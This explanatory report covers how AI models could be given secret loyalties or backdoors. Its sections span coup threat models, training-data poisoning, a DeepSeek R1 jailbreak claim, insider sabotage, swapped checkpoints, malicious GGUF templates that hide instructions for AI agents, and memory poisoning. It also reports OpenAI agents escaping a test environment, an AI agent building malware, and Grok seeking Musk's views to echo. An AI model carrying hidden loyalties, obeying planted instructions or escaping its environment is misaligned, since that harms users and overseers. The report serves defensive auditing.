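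xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It said that Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI changed the system prompt to require independent analysis. According to Willison (2025), it also told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity or preferences. Two days earlier, xAI had said that it was working on a fix to the model itself.

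xAI had an interest in calling the behaviour accidental, but Willison had reached a similar conclusion before the company's statement. The searches were also visible in the reasoning that users could open and read, which is a strange choice for someone trying to hide a loyalty. Neither point shows what happened in training, and The Decoder noted that xAI had not released a system card, a document describing a model's training and evaluation. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests one way it could have happened by accident: serving Musk's interests may have been a good proxy for whatever the training rewarded.

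Forethought's summary of Kwon's paper limits the term "secret loyalty" to loyalties that somebody caused intentionally. By that standard, the published evidence doesn't show that Grok had one. Grok's behaviour varied with the topic and wording of the question, and nobody reported that it depended on who was asking. A saboteur could still pass off a deliberate loyalty as an accidental one of this kind, or as ordinary bias.

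### Why a hidden loyalty could concentrate power

The main case for concern is political. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers have often refused orders to help with a coup. If AI systems replaced enough of these people, a leader who controlled the systems would no longer need their cooperation.

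A leader could demand such loyalty openly, but a secret loyalty might get past laws and institutions that would block an open one. Davidson and colleagues are most worried about executives at leading AI companies. In their scenario, a chief executive tells the company's AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models then help build their successors and pass the loyalty on, until secretly loyal systems work throughout the government and the armed forces. Because a company can copy one model many times, a few compromised systems could supply a whole workforce.

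An ordinary backdoor is much less suited to this, because someone has to choose its payload before knowing what opportunities will arise. A model with a general loyalty could respond to events its principal never foresaw.

The scenario depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Davidson and colleagues were writing. They thought planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model unnoticed would have been very difficult at that time, because it would have taken too much technical effort. They expected this to change as AI took over AI research, because the AI could do the work and fewer people would be watching.

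Banerjee (May 2026) sets three conditions for catastrophic harm. The principal must be able to train the intended loyalty, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must be capable and well placed enough to act on it. He thinks the first condition is already met or nearly so, and that the third will be met once AI can automate AI research, but he is least certain about the second.

Banerjee also thinks secret loyalties are easier to defend against than harmful goals that arise by accident. One principal is unlikely to compromise every leading developer, so a government could have models from several companies check each other's work. This defence weakens if one company pulls far ahead, which he considers more likely than not. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out a risk for the principal, who could hand power to a model that appears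 loyal but has learned some other goal.

### Are narrow loyalties just backdoors?

Nobody has publicly demonstrated the kind of loyalty in Davidson's scenario. Davidson and colleagues reserve the term "secret loyalties" for systems that reliably and flexibly pursue their controllers' interests. They explicitly exclude models with a few preset abnormal behaviours, so Lamerton and Roger's models would not qualify. A follow-up, *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs*, reports a wider range of actions, but only in one model with 1.5 billion weights and for one principal. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon* describes the two researchers' programme and treats catastrophic loyalties as something that may become possible.

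The existing examples could arguably be called ordinary backdoors. In their online account, Lamerton and Roger describe secret loyalties as "a specific kind of backdoor" and say that their models' behaviours were defined in advance rather than freely chosen to serve the politician. Their tests changed the user's intentions and the politician's name. A model that had only learned to encourage extremists who mention a certain name would pass those tests, even if it had no general tendency to advance that person's interests.

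A model trained to favour one principal can also favour other people. One of their control models, trained on simpler data than the others, also encouraged extremists who supported the wrong politician in 19 of 100 conversations, though the researchers think the true figure is closer to 13. The mistakes were concentrated among politicians who shared political characteristics with the intended one. The model may have learned to favour a type of politician, which would serve a principal poorly if their rivals were of the same type.

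To show a broader loyalty, researchers would need to find the model helping its principal in ways its training examples didn't cover. They might ask it to summarise a poll or compare two budgets, and check whether it consistently treats the politician more favourably than similar politicians. Lamerton and Roger's published tests don't include ordinary political tasks like these.

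## Where could tampering enter during training?

Lamerton and Roger ran every part of their models' training themselves. At an AI company, many people share that work, and anyone outside the company can contribute by publishing a web page that the developer later collects for training. The table lists what someone could change at each stage of training, in order.

| Stage | What there is to change | Who can normally change it |
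|---|---|---|
| Public data | Web pages, code repositories, published datasets | Anyone who publishes online, and the staff who collect and filter the material |
| Purchased or generated data | Text from data vendors, or text written by another model | The vendor's staff and contractors, and whoever runs the other model |
| Post-training data | Example answers and people's ratings of answers | Employees, contractors and sometimes users |
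| Training code | Programs that load data, score answers and adjust the weights | Engineers, researchers, and the maintainers of outside packages |
| Checkpoints | Saved copies of the weights | People and programs with permission to write to the storage |

### Web pages that change after selection

Many large datasets are only lists of web addresses. Storage costs, privacy and copyright keep the maintainers from publishing the content, so each developer downloads it separately, often long after the maintainers chose it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that the content may have changed by then. When a domain name expires, someone else can buy it and put anything at the old addresses.

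The team examined ten image datasets. For $1,000, a buyer could have taken over lapsed domains that hosted at least 0.02 to 0.79 percent of the images, depending on the dataset. For $60, the buyer could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. That share had been enough in some earlier poisoning experiments. The buyer would not have controlled the captions, which the maintainers had already fixed in the list.

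Carlini and colleagues found a different weakness in datasets built from periodic snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors undo vandalism within a few minutes on average, but an edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in it. The team knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time.

Maintainers can guard against later changes by publishing a hash of each item, a short fingerprint computed from its content. Developers can then discard any item that no longer matches its hash. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted this check after the researchers contacted them. The check also rejects items with harmless changes, such as a resized image, and accepts anything that was already harmful when the maintainers first collected it. For snapshots, the researchers suggested collecting pages in random order, or waiting long enough for moderators to undo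 bad edits.

### What 250 documents can do

An attacker may need only a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, however large the dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

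The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a model's text consists of unlikely tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the text before it. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably deteriorated. In the models whose training data included 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training.

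The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. In K2-Horizon's pretraining data, the same amount would be about one token in 36 million.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, says the team chose gibberish because it is easy to measure and appears without any fine-tuning. But producing gibberish is also very simple to learn. To sabotage one ministry's software, a model would have to recognise the ministry from varied clues and then write working code with a subtle flaw. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to backdoor code or get round a model's safeguards than to produce gibberish. It is unclear whether the constant number of poisoned documents holds for such behaviours or for models above 13 billion weights.

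Souly and colleagues got a similar result with a slightly more demanding payload, a switch from English to German, in a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights. Further training on clean data slowly weakened that backdoor. They did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training.

An experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that the behaviour an attacker tries to implant matters a great deal. They used 2,500 poisoned documents totalling about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than Souly's 250 documents contained. After post-training, their largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4 percent of prompts. With 200 times as much poisoned text, the figure was 20 percent. The two experiments differ in several other ways, and the 1.4 percent comes from a single run, so we can't tell how much of the gap between Hu's and Souly's results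 is due to Hu's more complicated payload.

Getting a few hundred documents into a dataset may not be very hard. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's team that an attacker could have altered up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text. Hu and colleagues cite later work by Graf and colleagues, who found that planted text can get into realistic collections of web pages.

Filters make poisoning harder, but they have to be extremely good. If a filter catches 99.9 percent of poisoned documents and the attack needs 250 to get through, the attacker has to publish about 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation for a hypothetical model with five trillion weights and find that the poisoned text would still be a tiny fraction of its training data. A filter that strict would probably also remove a lot of useful text.

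Anthropic is more optimistic and argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. If the developer has recorded the address and download time of every page, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend, an investigator who finds one poisoned page can look for others from the same source.

### Was DeepSeek R1 poisoned?

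Banerjee and Aarne state that Pliny the Liberator "successfully backdoored" DeepSeek R1 through public code repositories. If true, this would be a rare example of poisoned web data changing a released model. Their source is a 0DIN blog post, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025). 0DIN rewards people for reporting flaws in AI systems.

According to the post, R1 dropped its restrictions when a prompt referred to Pliny's work, even without internet access. Figueroa and Pliny inferred that R1 must have learned from Pliny's repository, a public collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. Under "Confirmation", they cite the prompt's success and a message in which Figueroa had called the episode data poisoning. They cite no examination of DeepSeek's training data and no statement from the company.

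The inference is plausible, since developers routinely train on public code. But R1 could also have learned about Pliny from other people's discussions of the jailbreaks, or the prompt could have worked as an ordinary jailbreak. Replacing Pliny's name with an invented one would be a useful test. If the prompt worked just as well, the repository would probably have little to do with it. Even if R1 learned from the repository, the post gives no evidence that Pliny published it to change R1.

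Pliny made a similar claim about Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max around the same time. The Stack reports that this jailbreak used the model's search tool to fetch text that Pliny had put on the web months earlier. The model read the text while answering, so the text didn't have to be in its training data. R1 had no internet access, which rules out this explanation in its case but doesn't establish that anyone planted a backdoor.

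### Purchased and generated data

A developer that buys training data depends on the vendor's staff and contractors not to tamper with it. Generating the data instead means relying on another model, which may have hidden behaviours of its own. Synthetic data can make up much of a model's pretraining text, as it did for K2-Horizon.

The public evidence of this risk comes from experiments. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that data generated by one model can pass on a fondness for a person or country to another model, even an unrelated one, after researchers have removed every mention of that person or country.

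Inspecting purchased examples one at a time also may not reveal what they will do in combination. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that a model fine-tuned on a few poisoned examples may fail to learn a backdoor, but that the same examples can produce a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same kind. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave it ambiguous which feature goes with the bad behaviour, and adding clean ones resolves this. They saw the effect in language models and in an image classifier.

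A buyer who fine-tunes a trial model on a vendor's data alone could get a reassuring result that doesn't hold for the full training mixture. It seems safer to also test a model trained on the final mixture, but that test has to include the trigger to reveal a backdoor.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each synthetic example and keeping a chain of custody for purchased data. These records let a developer who finds one bad batch trace the rest, though they do not show that an example is harmless. Banerjee and Aarne also say more research is needed on how a vendor could give a buyer credible assurance.

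### Example answers and human ratings

Post-training uses smaller and more carefully chosen datasets. Some contain example answers. Others record which of two answers people preferred, and training makes the model more likely to give answers of the preferred kind. Most of this data is private, so an attacker would usually need an insider's access. Souly and colleagues note that external contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an attacker could infiltrate them, but there has been less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to poison the web.

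Souly's team also tested poisoning at this stage by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. That service gives customers their own version of a model, so the experiment did not affect anyone else's.

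Attackers can also plant a backdoor through ratings. Rando and Tramèr, cited by Souly and colleagues, poisoned the data from which a model learns people's preferences. Some companies also train models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that a group of users could try to influence a model this way.

For this stage, Banerjee and Aarne propose requiring more than one person to approve a change to a dataset, keeping the data in storage that nobody can overwrite, and logging every filter and edit. The log would show any edit that nobody approved. It would also show which authorised employee made a change, but not why, so a person or a monitor like Lamerton and Roger's would still have to read the data.

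Banerjee and Aarne also suggest regularly adding known bad examples to check that the filters still catch them. If the filters start missing these examples, somebody may have tampered with the filters.

### Training code and the ByteDance intern

Training code controls which data the model is trained on, how a program scores the model's answers and how the weights change in response. Someone who can edit the code can alter any of these without changing the approved datasets.

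ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, says an intern interfered with training in 2024. Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the intern belonged to the commercialisation technology team, which works on advertising. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August but confirmed this publicly only in October, after rumours spread on Chinese social media.

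In the statement, quoted by Futurism, ByteDance said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. It said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models.

The scale of the damage is disputed. The full headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024) gives a figure of $10 million. Online reports claimed that the incident affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost millions of dollars. TechNode reported in October 2024 that ByteDance called those claims exaggerated. The company had reasons to play down a security failure, though it later asked a court for a large sum.

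ByteDance sued the former intern that November. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that a court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted the case, in which the company sought 8 million yuan in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to a second report, by TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleged that the intern, a doctoral student, had tampered with the project's code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources.

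Insurance Journal (2024) describes the target as infrastructure for training large language models, which seems to conflict with ByteDance's statement that its large models were unaffected. The reports rely on that statement and on ByteDance's claims in the lawsuit, so they give only one party's account.

The case is a documented example of an insider disrupting training, not planting a backdoor. Nobody reported that a model had learned a hidden behaviour. Disruption makes training fail or perform badly, which gives colleagues a reason to investigate, whereas someone planting a backdoor needs the training to succeed. The case does suggest that a fairly junior person could have enough access to alter training code, allegedly over two months.

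Software developers ordinarily check code by recording who changed each line and having a second person review it. After the Orion attack, SolarWinds also began comparing the results of three separate builds. AI developers cannot easily do the same because training is not deterministic, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. Two untampered runs with the same code and data can produce different weights, so a difference between them would not prove tampering. Banerjee and Aarne recommend research into training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly.

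A developer can also record the data each run uses. Forethought proposes a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training, partly to stop an attacker from adding untracked data. To catch altered code, the record would have to come from the training run itself, because a list of approved datasets would not show what the code loaded.

### Replaced checkpoints

A checkpoint is a set of files, so someone could replace it between two stages of training. They could train the backdoored replacement elsewhere, without poisoning the developer's data.

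A rough Forethought note from January 2026 reported one researcher's suspicion that leading AI companies did not yet reliably prevent someone from swapping a widely used model for another. Better auditing would not help if the replacement had never been audited. The note is not evidence that a swap has happened.

The basic check is again for the developer to record a checkpoint's hash when saving it and confirm that the hash still matches before the next use. This reveals a replacement unless the attacker can also change the record. Signed checkpoints are meant to make the record harder to forge.

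Comparing hashes works only while the file is supposed to stay the same. During training the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. A developer could in principle save the model at every step, but if K2-Horizon's largest model took 100,000 steps, the weights alone would fill about 76 petabytes (758 gigabytes times 100,000). Banerjee and Aarne would ideally also keep the training data and settings for each step, and they acknowledge that storage would become a serious bottleneck.

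Developers usually save checkpoints at intervals, along with a measure of how well each one predicts text it was not trained on. Banerjee and Aarne argue that crude changes to the weights, such as adding random noise, would stand out in these records because the model's predictions would suddenly get worse. They therefore treat direct changes as a lower priority than poisoned data. But their examples all involve changes that damage the model. A small, targeted edit, like the one Microsoft's researchers made to a few neurons, might not visibly reduce performance, so comparing hashes becomes more important.

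### Who might do it

Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign governments the most likely to tamper with a model. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely to do so, but expect terrorist groups to succeed less often. They think criminals who want money will mostly prefer ransomware or theft. Their judgements draw on attacks against other technologies because there is hardly any public record of tampering with AI models.

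The categories overlap, since a government can recruit an employee. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that a jury convicted a software engineer in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of Google's AI trade secrets for China's benefit. The case shows that people with access to a leading developer's systems sometimes misuse that access for another country, but it is not an example of tampering, because the engineer copied information and did not alter a model.

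ByteDance alleged that the motive was a personal grievance. Banerjee and Aarne expect the threat of prosecution to deter some insiders. They know of no court that has tested how the main US computer-crime law applies to an employee who uses authorised access to subvert a model.

They think executives might be tempted to give a model a secret loyalty if its abilities suddenly leapt ahead. They cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents for unchecked power inside companies. None involved an AI model, but Volkswagen's is a close parallel in one respect. Its cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only then. Because the company itself had built this into its cars, an outside review of its suppliers would not have helped.

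Banerjee and Aarne thought that models at the time probably could not tamper with a successor's training. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 its own models escaped from a test environment and compromised parts of its research infrastructure, so an insider can be an AI agent. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents were trying to solve the test. One of them replaced a trusted software image in an internal store with its own version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload had run it.

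## Where could tampering enter between the finished model and the user?

A customer can get tampered answers from a model even if training produced exactly the weights its developer intended. After training, somebody stores the weights, perhaps converts them to a smaller format, loads them into a program and adds other text to the user's question. Different people often control these steps.

| Link in the serving chain | Who normally controls it | What a defender can inspect |
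|---|---|---|
| Model hub | The hub's owner, and the account holder who uploaded the model | The account, the file's hash and its history of changes |
| Converted copy or adapter | Often a volunteer with no tie to the developer | The copy's behaviour, compared with the original's |
| Chat template | Whoever made the file | The template's full text |
| Runtime (the program that runs the model) | The user or a cloud host | Its version and hash, on the defender's own machine |
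| System prompt | The company that operates the service | The text, if the operator publishes it |
| Stored memory | The user and the provider | The entries saved in that user's account |
| Router | The company that operates the service | Often no more than a label naming the model that answered |

### Hubs, copies and adapters

People who run an open-weight model themselves usually download it from a hub such as Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish models. Account holders can replace a model's files after publishing them, and an intruder in the hub's systems might be able to change many models at once. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that AI agents hacked the platform earlier in 2026. In July, the platform held more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safety restrictions, so an altered copy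 of a famous model from an unfamiliar account is not unusual.

Some uploads are simply malware. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises research by the security company JFrog on a fake Llama model published on 24 November 2026, whose files stole credentials from the computer that loaded them. An AI agent had built the malware, which first stole credentials from the agent's own computer. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved on the same day. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes similar malware in files labelled as adapter weights. Hugging Face had flagged them as unsafe, but anyone could still download them when Ali reported them in May.

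An attacker who changes the model's own behavior does not need to run malicious code on the user's computer. Antipov (2026) reports in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* that the security specialist Katie Paxton-Fear made an open-weight model write vulnerable code in about an hour for less than $100, and that David Kaplan of the company Origin built one that quietly emailed out data during drug-development work.

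Converting a model to a quantised copy, which has less precise weights, can also change its behaviour. *Mind the Gap* showed that an attacker can exploit this to make a model that looks harmless at full precision but misbehaves once quantised. The attack worked on three language models and nine types of quantisation. The two versions differed by 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for inserting content of the attacker's choice and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

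A hash check works only on an exact copy of the developer's release, because conversion changes the file. If the developer is trustworthy, the simplest solution is to use the developer's own quantised build or convert the original in-house. Neither protects against a malicious developer, so someone must still test the version that will run. Researchers have also begun to scan adapters for backdoors.

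### How added text changes a model's behaviour

Developers train chat models on conversations laid out in a fixed format, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The chat template is a small program that puts a new conversation into this format. GGUF, a popular file format for running models on one's own computer, stores the template in the same file as the weights, as NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* explains.

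A template can also add text that the user never sees, as can a system prompt or a stored memory. All of it becomes part of the model's input, so what the model computes is roughly

P(answer | weights, template text, system prompt, stored memory, user's message)

This is the probability of each possible answer given everything after the bar. Somebody who changes the input can therefore get a different response from the same weights. A model that answers a question about the economy neutrally may answer it in French, or with a political slant, if someone adds a line instructing it to. The weights and their hash would stay the same, so an auditor who examined them would find no change.

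Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described attacks through GGUF templates in 2025. It warned that an attacker can show a clean template on a model's web page while the download contains a different one, so a reviewer has to open the downloaded file. PyPI's *ggufdoctor* page describes a free tool that can help by running sample conversations through a file's template and reporting where the result differs from what the original model would receive.

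### Five malicious repositories among 3.27 million

Attackers have used poisoned templates in real attacks. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. Fewer people may have been affected, since one person can download a file several times.

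One account had published two of the five models. Their files contained a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, stored after the weights in a section that runtimes never read. The trojan could not start by itself. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the account uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November and rewrote their templates on 26 November. The new templates instructed the model to begin every answer with a command that would start the trojan if the user ran it. A review of the templates on 25 November would have missed this, which is a good reason to keep using the exact version one has reviewed.

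A second account published the other three. When a user's message contained a common phrase, their templates added a hidden instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. This is a working backdoor, with a trigger and a payload, but the model's weights need not contain any trace of it. Neither account seems to have selected victims by identity.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). Removing a model from one hub does not remove copies elsewhere. On 29 November, KIberblick found a file with the same hash as one of the malicious models on Ollama, another service that distributes models, where it had been downloaded 173 times.

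### What the scan could see

Düzgün's tool checks a model file for extra data and its template for suspicious instructions, without running the model. It can also rebuild a clean file with the same weights, which works because the attackers had put nothing harmful in them. If someone had fine-tuned a model to sabotage one customer's code, the rebuilt file would still contain the backdoor.

So five in 3.27 million is not an estimate of how many models have backdoors. It is also too low as a rate for malicious GGUF files. Faisal reports that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF models, which makes the rate about one in 45,000. The count also excludes JFrog's 13 repositories, which Hugging Face had removed two days before the scan.

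*Canary*, an unsigned web page, reports a higher figure of 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models. The two audits may have defined "malicious" differently, or Canary may have counted demonstrations by researchers. The other audit deserves more weight because a named researcher gives details of each case, but even Canary's rate is only about one in 7,700. Templates are one of the easier parts of the serving chain to check because anyone can read the instructions that both audits looked for.

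The runtime then loads the file and produces the answers. On a personal computer, the user chooses the runtime and can verify its version and hash, but a cloud customer can't. The same model can also behave differently on different hosts. In one study, DeepSeek-R1's answers on Chinese topics stood out except when Amazon hosted it. Attestation is meant to give customers evidence of what a remote system is running.

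### Two unapproved changes to Grok

Changing a system prompt takes far less work than retraining a model, and the change affects every conversation that uses the prompt. xAI has disclosed two changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025 that it said nobody had approved.

In February, users on X noticed that Grok's prompt told it to ignore all sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", thinking it would help, and that Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out. Babuschkin took the episode as evidence that "the system is working as it should", because users could read the prompt.

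Users could read the prompt only by getting Grok to reveal it. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that the prompt also included an instruction never to display it. The article also says that reviewers reportedly missed the change before a larger update went out, which is hard to reconcile with the account that an employee consulted nobody.

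The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok's account on X began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as ones about business software. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which xAI says that an unauthorised modification had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Someone had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes.

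xAI named nobody and did not publish the altered text. Grok itself produced a version when users asked, but AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* cautions that Grok may have made it up. It also notes a suggestion that the instruction reached Grok through some other tool. In that case, publishing the main prompt would not have exposed it.

Users discovered both changes quickly because they were crude. Anyone could run into the May change by asking Grok about an unrelated topic. If the change had applied to only a few hundred accounts, far fewer people could have noticed it, and other users who tried to reproduce their complaints would have seen normal answers.

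Grok's prompt once contained the information that an identity-based condition would need. In December 2024, Willison noted that it started with the user's name, X handle and location. He passed on examples from the security researcher Johann Rehberger of instructions that used these details to give chosen people a different answer. An outsider could plant such instructions in material that Grok would read. The examples were harmless, such as replacing one city's name with another's for users in the United States. xAI closed Rehberger's reports as "Informational".

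### Did xAI keep its promises?

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It also promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI did publish prompts, but not all of them. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, and its official account blamed several lines in its instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend the "politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that this line had never appeared in the published prompts. He concluded that xAI was updating them by hand and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically.

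Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still credited xAI in November 2025 with regularly releasing its full system prompts. Of the eight developers the institute assessed, only xAI and Anthropic then published any system prompts for their leading models. But a copy of xAI's GitHub page from that autumn shows the last update as 2 September. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, which seems to date from about May 2026, lists the collection as "Inactive" and last changed six months earlier. xAI had released two new versions of Grok since that change. In April 2026 Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the prompts of its chat products.

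For a while xAI published some of what it had promised, but it then appears to have stopped. Outsiders can't tell whether it kept its other two promises. The July incident doesn't show that someone bypassed the new checks, because xAI never described those instructions as unauthorised.

Even a complete archive of published prompts would miss some tampering. AI Futures Project expects public prompts to prevent the quickest abuses, but says a company with a long-term plan could train the same bias into the weights, where it would be subtler and wouldn't appear in any prompt. A company could also publish one prompt and use another, which AI Futures Project relies on whistleblowers and the ordinary legal penalties for corporate lying to discourage. The developer of an open-weight model may have no control over the prompt, because whoever hosts the model chooses it, as Future of Life Institute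 notes about the Chinese developer Zhipu.

### What a stored preference can do

An assistant's memory differs between users by design, so a change to one user's memory can affect that user alone. In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how a single stored preference affects the code that assistants write. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok to remember that the user preferred an insecure way of programming because it made debugging easier. In separate conversations, they gave the assistants 194 programming tasks in five languages and tested the resulting code.

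The memories raised the share of vulnerable code by between 2.7 and 50.3 percentage points, depending on the assistant and the language. Warnings to the user rose by 5.4 to 14.0 points less than the flaws did. ChatGPT mentioned the stored preference in only 2.3 percent of cases and Gemini in 10.3 percent. A developer who had forgotten an old remark would therefore rarely learn why the code was insecure.

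The team wrote each memory to match the weakness that the task was designed to test, so these increases are probably larger than most users would experience. They were also studying carelessness rather than sabotage, and the assistants were arguably doing what the user had asked. But the user need not have typed the preference. Chen and colleagues note that ChatGPT can save one from material the user gives it, even a code comment.

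The most effective defence was a filter that caught every risky memory in the experiment and returned the code to its usual level of security. Asking for secure code in each request reduced the share of vulnerable code by 19.7 to 33.6 percentage points, but could also reduce the share of programs that worked by up to 15.9 points. Users can also read and delete what an assistant has saved. An outside auditor with a new account would have no memories to find, so an organisation that suspects a problem would need to examine the accounts its staff use.

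### The router

A router is software that chooses which model answers a request, usually to save money or to suit the task, so a user who has tested one model may get an answer from another. The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Bot and Claude* (2026) reports that Musk said Grok Bot would use whichever model was best for a task, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that the product's documents are inconsistent about whether users can see which model answered. Software writes that site's articles, so this is weak evidence, but a customer could easily check before buying whether the product shows which model answered.

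None of the cases above involved a tampered router, but one could single out a customer using the service's account records, whereas a backdoor in the weights would have to rely on clues in the text. The Notepad++ attackers were in the same position when they sent a malicious file only to the users they had chosen. To rule out this kind of tampering, an auditor needs the operator's routing rules and logs, or at least answers collected through the customer's own account.

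### Differences that services declare

Services already use account information to vary their answers for publicly stated reasons. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT applies extra restrictions if it estimates that a user is under 18, and that adults it misjudges can verify their age. Developers also give approved security professionals and biologists help that they withhold from other users of the same models because the information could assist an attack.

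Disclosure separates these rules from an identity-conditioned backdoor, as it does for access control built into a model. The provider has said whom the rule covers, how it changes answers and what someone can do about a mistake. It also helps if the service tells users when the rule has affected their answer. A biologist who gets a refusal can apply for access, but one who gets a subtly wrong protocol may use it.

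Disclosure doesn't have to include every detail. AI Futures Project would let companies black out dangerous passages in their published rules if they explained why. An auditor can still compare the service's behaviour with what the company has announced and investigate any discrepancy.

Critics say developers do not always meet this standard. In June 2026, Fortune reported in a headline that Anthropic stood accused of "secret sabotage" because Claude Fable 5 "silently limits capabilities" for AI researchers and developers. A developer may have good safety reasons for such a limit. But if the limit reduces the quality of a user's work and the developer doesn't tell them, the user cannot distinguish it from tampering.

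## Can a planted behaviour be found by testing or inspecting the model?

Auditors have found planted behaviours in test models, but average scores are nearly useless for finding one aimed at a small group. Suppose that one test prompt in 1,000 comes from the targeted group, and that the model normally fails on 5 percent of prompts. If a backdoor raises the group's failure rate to 50 percent, the overall rate becomes

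0.999 × 5% + 0.001 × 50% = 5.045%

To detect that change reliably, a tester would need about 3.7 million answers from the backdoored model and as many from a clean version. If every prompt came from the targeted group, about 20 answers from each model would be enough.

### Changing only who is asking

In a matched test, the auditor gives the model the same tasks under several identities and changes nothing else. One version of the prompt might name a ministry as the user's employer, and another a furniture shop. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 this way. Any added detail can change a model's answers a little, so it helps to include several identities that nobody would want to target.

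The number of answers needed for each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. A z₁ of 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and a z₂ of 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise from 5 to 10 percent, the auditor needs about 430 answers per group.

An auditor who compares many groups needs a stricter threshold for each comparison. The Bonferroni correction sets it by dividing 5 percent by the number of comparisons. With 100 groups, the threshold is 0.05 percent, which raises z₁ to 3.48 and n to about 1,030 answers per group. The whole test takes about 104,000 answers, including one control group, which is feasible if software grades them.

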